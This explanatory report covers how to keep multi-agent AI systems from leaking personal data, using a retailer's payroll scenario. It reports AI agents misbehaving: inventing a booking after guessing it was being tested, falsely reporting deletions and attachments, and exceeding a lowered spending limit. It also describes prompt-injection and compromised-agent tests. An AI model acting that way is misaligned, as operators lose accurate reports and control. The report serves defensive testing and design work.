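Suppose the HR agent writes to the budget agent: "Warehouse payroll for November was $212,000, up $8,000 because our new operations manager, Ruth Cole, earns $96,000 a year."

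To detect protected values, RECONS first uses pattern rules and software that recognises names, amounts and similar items. A language model, Mistral-Small-24B, then looks for sensitive statements with no fixed form, such as a remark that someone is facing a lawsuit. In this message, RECONS should find the total, the name and the salary. It then looks up whether the budget agent may have each one. With the retailer's disclosure table as its rules, the results would be:

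| Detected value | May the budget agent have it? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| $212,000, payroll total | Yes | Leave unchanged |
| Ruth Cole, name | No | Replace with a pseudonym |
| $96,000, salary | No | Remove |

The budget agent receives the total it needs. If the HR agent sent the same message privately to the finance director for the annual pay review, RECONS would deliver it unchanged. Blanket redaction would treat both messages the same way, and if it recognised the payroll total as sensitive, it would remove the total from the budget agent's message too.

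The cleaned message still reveals the salary, because the budget agent can work it out from the $8,000 rise. RECONS checks each value separately, not what a reader could calculate from the rest of the message, so the retailer would have to protect the monthly rise as well.

RECONS chooses a transformation to suit each value. It encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, so that software expecting an account number still works and someone with the key can recover the original. It rewrites sensitive prose, checks the result, and redacts the passage if three attempts fail. It can also add random noise to amounts. In the team's tests on invented figures, the noisy amount always stayed within 10,000 of the true one. That may suit a sales forecast, but removal is safer for salaries, because knowing that Ruth Cole earns between $86,000 and $106,000 would still tell a colleague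 too much.

At first, only a language model checked the rewrites, and it accepted some that still contained the protected value word for word. Ogundoyin and Ikram added a text search for the value, which cut the number of transformed values that still counted as disclosed from 67 to 7.

### What RECONS stopped and what it missed

Ogundoyin and Ikram tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it, each with six arrangements of agents. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B. Protected values appeared 34,884 times in the agents' messages, tool calls, memory, logs and other channels. The rules prohibited 34,581 of these appearances and permitted 303.

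| Method | Prohibited disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitiser | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

(The paper gives 0% for permitted disclosures with no sanitiser. This makes little sense when nothing was removed, so the table omits it.)

The 96.7% is high because the count includes only places where a protected value had already appeared against the rules. The figure therefore does not measure how often agents leak data.

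RECONS let through slightly more prohibited disclosures than blanket redaction did, but it kept about 285 of the 303 permitted ones, while blanket redaction kept about 62. All 303 came from ten scenarios, so the size of this gap could be quite different in another company. RECONS is still likely to keep more, because blanket redaction ignores the recipient and so can't tell a permitted disclosure from a prohibited one.

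A failure rate of nearly three in ten is too high for salaries, because a single failure reveals the salary. If the HR agent wrongly included Ruth Cole's salary in ten messages, and each had a 29.25% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.7075¹⁰, or about 97%. RECONS did best on values such as names and addresses, of which 17.6% got through. Even at that rate, the chance over ten messages would be about 86%. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which they would not be in practice, since a detector that misses one phrasing will probably miss it every time.

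RECONS failed to detect the disclosed value in 9,657 (95.5%) of the 10,116 prohibited disclosures that remained, so the rules did not cause those failures. In another 452 cases, it found the value but could not identify a recipient, as with a log or a tool call, and applied a general rule for that type of data. If the retailer perfected its rules but kept the same detector, 27.9% of prohibited disclosures would still get through. If it halved the number of missed values and handled the newly found ones correctly, the figure would fall to about 15%.

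An experiment with simpler rules supports the same conclusion. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the recipient check with a fixed list of permitted fields, the share of prohibited disclosures that remained rose only from 29.25% to 29.81%, and all 303 permitted disclosures were kept. Checking the recipient still matters in principle, but it can't block a value that hasn't been detected.

Some detection problems are easy to fix. During development, RECONS found only 19.6% of local phone numbers, but adding a recogniser for their format raised this to 99.3%. The retailer could write similar recognisers for its staff numbers and order codes. Protected details whose sensitivity depends on their meaning, such as diagnoses and internal assessments, are much harder to detect, and RECONS let through 55.7% of them.

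The true failure rate may be somewhat higher than 29.25%, because Mistral-Small-24B both checked the rewritten text and helped score the final results. A disclosure too subtle for that model to detect would have counted as a success.

### Formats with no room for a salary

A fixed message format limits what an agent can send, without anyone having to find the salary in the message. If the reply to the budget agent has fields only for a department, a month and a total, it has no place for Ruth Cole's name or an explanation.

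In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rank formats by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from eight options carries three (2³ = 8), and free text has no such limit. The software can enforce a format by allowing the model to write only words or numbers that fit it.

A format limits how much information a message can carry, but the wrong information can still fit. For example, a confused HR agent could put the $96,000 salary in the field for a payroll total. The fixed payroll query prevents this because the database fills in the number. An agent could also work out a salary from a series of yes-or-no answers. By asking whether the salary is above a given amount, it could find any whole-dollar salary up to $131,072 in 17 questions, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. The retailer should therefore predefine the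 questions agents can ask as well as the format of the answers.

A structured message can still leak data through any field that accepts free text. Tool calls have named fields, but they had the most prohibited disclosures left after RECONS (43.9%) of all the channels Ogundoyin and Ikram measured. Many of their fields accept any text, and RECONS's detector found protected values there less often than in ordinary messages. Adding one optional "notes" field to the payroll reply would undo most of its protection.

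### Labels that follow the data

Fixed formats suit routine requests, but some handoffs need free text. Information-flow control protects these handoffs by labeling data at its source and carrying the label to everything derived from it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that does this for AI agents.

One kind of label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. For the retailer, the labels might be:

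- Ruth Cole's salary: {HR agent, finance director}
- Warehouse payroll total: {HR agent, finance director, budget agent}
- A message based on both: {HR agent, finance director}

*Flowsh* (2026) gives the rule that data may be sent only if every recipient may read it. The budget agent isn't on the combined list, so the software blocks the message. It would also block a paraphrase of the salary, because the paraphrase has the same label.

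The labels can also be far too strict. Once the HR agent has read the salary, everything it writes gets the salary's label, even a message about a meeting room. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES combines the labels of everything processed by its planner, the model that chooses the next action, and checks each tool call against the combined label.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding restricted data from the planner. It stores a query's result under a name such as "payroll_1" and shows the planner only the name. The planner can forward payroll_1 without reading it, and the software checks the data's label before sending. If the planner needs a fact from the hidden data, it can query an isolated model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the answer to a fixed format. The planner may also open the data, but it takes on the data's label and is blocked from some later actions.

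A second label records whether data came from a trusted source. If an agent has read untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, the software can refuse any action with serious consequences. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, the benchmark recorded 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES when it hid data but ran no checks, and three when the checks were on. The team judged those three to be scoring errors.

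These tests measured attacks, not accidental oversharing like that in the retailer's payroll example. During the tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data and used the sending rule to protect confidential data. That rule should also stop accidental leaks, because it doesn't depend on why the agent is sending the data.

#### What the labels guarantee

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that protected data will not flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It doesn't cover what others can infer from an agent's actions. Suppose the HR agent opens a budget review whenever a new employee earns over $90,000. The budget agent can infer from the review that the salary is above that amount, even though no message contained it. Costa and colleagues point out that preventing such inferences would essentially mean banning an agent from taking any publicly visible action after it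 reads a secret.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels and rules are correct and that the tools work as intended. FIDES inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the email may have gone to others. If someone at the retailer copied salaries into an unlabelled spreadsheet and the system treated unlabelled data as public, the salaries would pass every check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model's context is also difficult to label because it mixes text from many sources in one stream. The paper recommends using labels alongside least-privilege controls, not instead of them.

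Labels also need exceptions. The payroll total comes from individual salaries, so by default it would have their label and the budget agent could never receive it. The retailer has to approve one trusted query that calculates the total and gives it a wider list of readers. This is called declassification. The limits on releasing totals still apply, because labels don't show when two permitted totals can together reveal a salary.

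In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES but chose not to let their agent request declassification. They reasoned that whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each action. The payroll total is an easier case because the same query goes to the same recipient every month, so a standing exception is reasonable.

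#### How labels spread between agents

With several agents, a strict label can spread until it applies to much of the system, which is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, because software might block those calls.

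Labels spread least when agents that needed to share data could do so directly. With five working agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the affected share. This is because the coordinator takes on the label of any data it passes along. At the retailer, a coordinator that passes a salary from the HR agent to the finance director may then be unable to write to customers.

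Adding agents diluted the labels but created more links to monitor. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, which supports letting only the HR agent look up salaries. None of the designs eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled declassification.

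### The cost in completed tasks

Strict controls block some legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES treats the agent's context as untrusted and blocks the payment. FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a thief's instruction because both arrive as untrusted text.

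| Control | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction from a known list (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| No sensitive data shared between agents (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Not reported | 35–65% |
| Label checks on an ordinary agent (Costa and colleagues) | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with label checks (Costa and colleagues) | 84.3% | 50.0% |

The figures for labels are averages over AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, with GPT-4o. The two teams used different tasks and models, so the table doesn't prove that redaction is cheaper than labels. It does show that the cost depends on how selective a control is. Redaction that respected each task's rules cost 4.7 percentage points, mostly in tasks where agents had a legitimate need to share data. Banning all sensitive sharing left between a third and two-thirds of tasks complete. (Ogundoyin and Ikram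 misquote this result as a fall of 30 to 65 points.)

The other controls are harder to compare. FlowSeal scored 72.4% on harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best rival defence. For RECONS, Ogundoyin and Ikram had a model score how well 120 cleaned passages preserved the original meaning, rather than measuring completed tasks. RECONS got 83.5%, while blanket redaction got 99.3%. That is weak evidence for blanket redaction, because a sentence with a blank in it can read well and still lack the number the recipient needs.

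Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table overstate the burden of using labels, because a business that doesn't trust its agent will have a person approve every consequential action, which is also a burden. They gave all their agents the same security requirement and counted how many AgentDojo tasks each could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the same agent with label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1% because it takes the rules into account when planning. If a document calls for ten actions, Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for the document once instead of asking for ten approvals.

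Better models further reduce the drop in task completion. With label checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points below an ordinary agent's when both used GPT-4o, but 6.3 points below when both used OpenAI's o1, because o1 was better at working with hidden data. Both models are old by late 2026, so a buyer should measure the drop again with current ones.

The fixed query is the best choice for the retailer's payroll request because it doesn't depend on a detector that misses three values in ten. Labels are worth the extra work where the HR agent has to write freely about individuals. A sanitiser such as RECONS suits messages where an occasional miss would be embarrassing but not serious, like customer-service notes that mention a shopper's phone number.

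## Testing the safeguards and responding when they fail

RECONS let through nearly three in ten prohibited disclosures when its designers tested it. The retailer won't know how well its controls work until it tests them on its own agents. Reid and colleagues advise testing the whole system, because agents that pass tests individually can still fail when they work together. The tests should run in a copy of the system, where mistakes can't lead to real payments or emails to real customers.

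### Planting invented salaries

To recognise a leaked salary wherever it turns up, testers can add invented employees to the copied personnel database, each with a salary that nobody really earns, such as $96,413. If every invented employee has a different salary, and the figures change between runs, testers can also tell which record and run a leaked figure came from.

El Yagoubi and colleagues planted three kinds of value: unique marker strings, fake identifiers in a valid format, and plausible facts in ordinary sentences. The retailer might plant a meaningless code in the salary record, a fake staff number, and a remark that the employee asked for a rise because of her divorce. Markers are the easiest to find, but agents seldom repeat them. Only 18 of the 226 leaks the team sorted contained one, so a test that relied on markers would make agents look much safer than they are.

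The rest of the copy should be as untidy as the real system. Baek and colleagues left irrelevant files and records in theirs, so agents had to choose what to read. Realism also matters because agents sometimes notice that they are being tested. When a flight-booking site didn't open, one agent concluded that it was in a demo environment, invented a reservation and added the flights to a calendar. Such a run is poor evidence of how the agent would treat a real customer's data.

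### Ordinary tasks, hostile documents and a compromised agent

The tests should start with ordinary work, such as the monthly forecast, a manager's question about pay and a customer's complaint. Some test conversations should be as long as real ones.

Next, testers hide instructions in documents the agents read, such as a returns form or a supplier's invoice, but control nothing else. Finally, they take over one agent, such as the delivery agent, and use its credentials to ask the other agents for salary data. AgentLeak has the same three levels of adversary.

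Testers should run every hostile task a second time without the attack, so the retailer can tell whether the attack caused a leak or the agent would have leaked anyway. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 79.9% of attacks succeeded, but they counted an attack as successful if any protected field leaked through any channel. Messages between agents leaked about as often without an attack.

After each run, testers should inspect all seven channels where a salary can appear, not just the final answer.

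Reid and colleagues also suggest breaking parts of the system on purpose, for example by corrupting a message or switching off an agent. The retailer should switch off the sanitiser and the permission service during a run and check that handoffs stop. If messages still go through unchecked, an ordinary outage could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

### Impostors at sign-in, account linking and payment

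The retailer needs to pair each impostor test with a similar-looking test that uses a genuine agent. Otherwise, it will learn how well it blocks impostors but not how many real customers it turns away.

| Where | Impostor | Genuine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | A program that uses a known agent's name to try stolen passwords | A customer's assistant that has a valid access token but no signature |
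| Account linking | Someone who knows an employee's email address but doesn't have her phone | The employee, who has just replaced her phone |
| Payment | A hijacked assistant that orders a laptop to a thief's address, within Maria's limits | Maria's assistant, ordering a laptop to her new home |

The two orders in the last row may differ only in the address. That test checks whether the confirmation request reaches Maria's phone and includes enough detail for her to spot a wrong address. The payment tests should also include a copied order and an order that arrives after Maria has cancelled her permission.

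To test account linking, testers can repeat the ServiceNow attack by supplying only an employee's email address, and the Instagram attack by asking for a reset code to be sent to a new email address. They should retry refused attempts in a new private channel under a copied display name, which is how an impostor succeeded in *Agents of Chaos*.

The staff who approve unusual requests need testing too. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known bad requests into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. A test request might be to send the payroll file to the retailer's auditor, with a wrong address in the recipient field.

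### Four rates to record

| Rate | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Handoffs that gave a recipient data it may not have | Handoffs where such data could have leaked |
| Permitted disclosures wrongly blocked | Items that a recipient needed, was entitled to and didn't get | All items that recipients needed and were entitled to |
| Impostors admitted | Attempts that gained access or got an action done | All impostor attempts |
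| Customers refused | Genuine attempts that failed | All genuine attempts |

A system that refused every request would leak no data and admit no impostors. The retailer should therefore set a limit for each of the four rates before testing starts, when nobody has a result to defend.

A run in which the agent never reached the risky step does not belong in any of these counts. Baek and colleagues marked such cases "NA", and for one model on one set of tasks they made up 19.1% of the safety criteria. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise reports and remove the sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The judge model assessed this favourably as a protective measure. A human reviewer pointed out that the run had never tested the agent's ability to remove sensitive details.

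### What each detection method misses

Exact matching searches for the planted text, so it will find "$96,413" but not "96413" or "about 96 thousand". Field matching looks for a type of value, such as a staff number or an amount of money, and can ignore differences in punctuation. It still misses a message saying that the new manager earns nearly twice as much as the supervisors. A language model used as a judge can recognise that this reveals her pay.

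El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 samples of text:

| Method | Leaks found | Harmless samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of planted markers | 8% | 0% |
| Markers and field matching | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |

(The paper also gives 4.8% as the judge's false-alarm rate.)

Field matching raises false alarms when harmless text has the same format as sensitive data. For example, the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321 contains what looks like a US Social Security number. The judge's errors are harder to predict. It missed some medical facts when a paraphrase kept the clinical meaning but left out the diagnosis code.

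A judge also needs enough of the conversation, because a "yes" that confirms a salary looks harmless on its own. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave their judge only a segment of each record. This limits how much confidential data the judge handles but could separate an answer from its question, so the retailer should keep each question and answer together.

Testers can adjust how similar a message must be to a protected fact before the judge counts it as a leak. At the lowest similarity threshold that El Yagoubi and colleagues tried, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless samples. At the highest, it missed 21.3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. The lower threshold is better before launch because people have time to check the flags.

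Narrow questions leave the judge less room for interpretation, so Baek and colleagues asked, for instance, whether an email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than anything sensitive. The judge should run on a different model from the agents. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. People should also check some of the messages that the judge passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal leaks the judge missed.

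Like a bot detector, a judge can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. If 1% of the retailer's 10,000 daily handoffs leaked data, the judge would find about 93 of the 100 leaks. Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 4.8%, it would also flag about 475 harmless handoffs, so only about one flag in six would be a real leak.

All three methods miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless-looking answers carry some information about a secret in its context, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. An attacking model trained to extract such secrets recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reviewer could not have identified any one message that revealed the number. Testing can't rule out this kind of leak, but withholding the secret from the agent prevents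 it.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the retailer runs 300 tests, each with one handoff, and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of 300 clean handoffs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, the true leak rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 leaks a day if there are 10,000 daily handoffs. The real number may be far lower, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

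In a test with no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that leaks happen no more than once a day at this volume, the retailer would need about 30,000 runs without a leak. A single leak in the original 300 runs would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real work. Thirty tasks repeated ten times each aren't 300 independent runs, because an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the repeats add no information and the upper limit is nearly 10%. Testing only straightforward payroll questions gives little evidence of how an agent will respond to an angry manager who demands a colleague's salary.

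The upper limit also assumes that the detector finds every leak. If it finds only a share r of them, the limit is roughly 3/(300r). With exact and field matching, which found 18% of leaks, the true rate could be as high as about 5.5%, or 550 leaks a day. With the judge, the limit would be just under 1.1%.

These numbers are another reason to use the fixed payroll query. Testers can read its code and check every field it returns, so they don't have to infer its safety from a sample.

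### When to test again

A clean test result applies only to the system tested. Leak rates vary widely between models and frameworks, and El Yagoubi and colleagues warn that framework updates can also change the results. A new agent can receive data nobody meant it to have. The retailer should therefore repeat the full test whenever it changes a model, a framework or the team of agents.

A vendor may update a model without telling the retailer, so the contract should require notice or let the retailer stay on a fixed version. The retailer can't rely on the vendor's own test results instead, because scores also depend on the test system, as Singapore and Korea found.

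Repeating the tests need not cost much. El Yagoubi and colleagues estimate that reproducing their experiments takes $400 to $600 in model calls, although staff time to review the results would cost the retailer more. After a small change, such as a reworded instruction, a shorter set of tests may be enough if it covers every leak found so far.

### A log that can trace a leak

To trace a leak, investigators have to follow data through several agents, each with its own record. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action, handoff and intermediate result, and giving each running copy of an agent its own ID so that two copies of the HR agent don't look like one. The log also needs to show whom the agent was acting for on each task, because one agent may serve many managers.

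A single task number should link all the entries. If the operations manager's salary reached the finance team, the log might show:

| Time | Agent | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | HR agent, copy 3 | Read a salary | Record 4471 |
| 09:14:05 | HR agent, copy 3 | Sent message 88 to the budget agent | Record 4471 |
| 09:14:09 | Budget agent, copy 1 | Saved note 17 | Message 88 |
| 09:20:31 | Budget agent, copy 1 | Sent report 6 to the finance team | Note 17 |

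An investigator who starts from record 4471 can follow these entries to everyone who may have received the salary, even if an agent paraphrased it. Ordinary software should fill in the source column by listing everything the agent had read by that point. This will produce some false leads, but an agent listing its own sources could leave one out.

The table omits the salary because IT staff can read the log. Replacing the salary with a code computed from it would help only if the calculation used a secret key. If it didn't, anyone could compute the code for every plausible salary and look for a match.

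Investigators will sometimes need the messages themselves. The retailer should encrypt them, keep them apart from the main log, delete them after a fixed period and record who opens them. An agent's written reasoning needs the same protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put protected data in its logs in 85% of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios but sent it to outside tools in 74%, because it sometimes wrote about data that it then withheld. Reid and colleagues still suggest recording how each agent interpreted a message, which can show where a mistake began. A reasonable compromise is to keep these records in restricted storage and delete them soon.

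Even with a complete log, investigators may not find a culprit, since harm can result from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished tasks from the records and measuring how long they take and what they miss. The retailer should try this before it has to investigate a real leak.

### What to do after a leak

The order of the response matters, because deleting data is of little use while agents are still passing it on.

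1. Revoke the credentials of every agent involved, including any that those agents have launched. The change must reach tasks already in progress. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that checked its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its principal lowered the limit partway through, and the agent closed the deal at a price above the new one.
2. Stop handoffs, including queued messages, scheduled reports and access to shared memory. Save a restricted copy of the logs and the agents' memory as evidence.
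3. Find every recipient. Follow the log from the original record, then search for paraphrases. The list should include people who opened a report, outside tools and any supplier that stores the logs.
4. Clear the data from memory and files, as well as from caches and shared folders. Telling an agent to ignore a note is not enough. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.
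5. Verify the deletion outside the agent, by searching the storage directly, since agents sometimes report deletions that never happened. Baek and colleagues saw similar false reports, including an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the agent had attached nothing. Backups need a deletion date of their own, or restoring one will bring the salary back.
6. Assess whether the law requires notice. This comes last because it depends on who received the data, but the legal deadline may already be running, so whoever handles data protection should hear about the leak on the first day.

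Before reconnecting the agents, the retailer should reproduce the leak in its test system and confirm that the repair stops it.

### When the law requires notice

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation must notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach that is likely to create a risk for individuals. Accidental disclosure can count as a breach, as CADE's *EDPB adopts common template for GDPR data breach reports* explains, so a leak isn't exempt just because no attacker was involved. The organisation must report the breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to Centraleyes' *EDPB Moves Toward a Common GDPR Breach Notification Template*. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally also requires the organisation to tell the people affected, in plain language.

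Suppose the operations manager's salary reached only the budget agent's memory, and the retailer deleted it before anyone read it. The risk to her is probably too low to require the retailer to notify the authority, but Article 33 still requires an internal record of the breach. If dozens of colleagues read the salary, the case for notifying is much stronger. If an agent gave Maria's new address to someone she was hiding from, the retailer should tell Maria at once, even if it is still investigating.

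The log will contain much of the information a notification needs. The European Data Protection Board's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026), a draft form, covers when the breach happened, when the organisation detected it and which other parties were involved. The board took comments until 5 August and has yet to decide when authorities will adopt the form, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopt draft data breach notification template* (2026).

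The deadline may also change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a proposal to extend it to 96 hours and require notice mainly for higher-risk breaches. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but had yet to hold talks with the Parliament. No obligation had changed by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make little difference, because a first report is necessarily brief and the details follow later.

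### When the other agent belongs to another company

If the retailer's agent sends too much customer data to a delivery company's agent, the retailer can revoke the credentials it issued and stop sending more, but only the delivery company can search its agents' memory for the data and delete it. The retailer therefore needs the delivery company's cooperation and should secure it when the two sign a contract.

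Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree in advance how they will respond jointly to leaks and report incidents to one another. The retailer's contract might name someone who can stop the delivery agent at any hour. It might also set a deadline for deleting the data and require evidence of the deletion. The companies also need a shared task number so that they can trace a task across both companies' logs.

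Each company can sign its part of the log so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the company has committed to that account, not that the recorded action took place. The retailer might still want an independent check after a serious leak.

Legal duties depend on the companies' roles. If the delivery company only processes customers' data on the retailer's behalf, the GDPR requires it to tell the retailer about a breach on its side without undue delay, and the retailer decides whether to notify the authority. If the delivery company decides for itself why and how it uses the data, it has its own duty to notify.

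The companies should test their agents together before connecting them. If a partner refuses, the retailer can build a stand-in for the partner's agent, though the results will depend on how well the retailer guessed the real agent's behaviour.

If data leaks to an anonymous visitor's agent, the retailer may have nobody to contact. It can block the session and close the route that the data took, but it can't make the visitor delete the data. It can make some leaked data less useful by cancelling an exposed access token or holding a parcel that a thief might intercept. It can't change a customer's home address or diagnosis, so in those cases it can only warn the person quickly.
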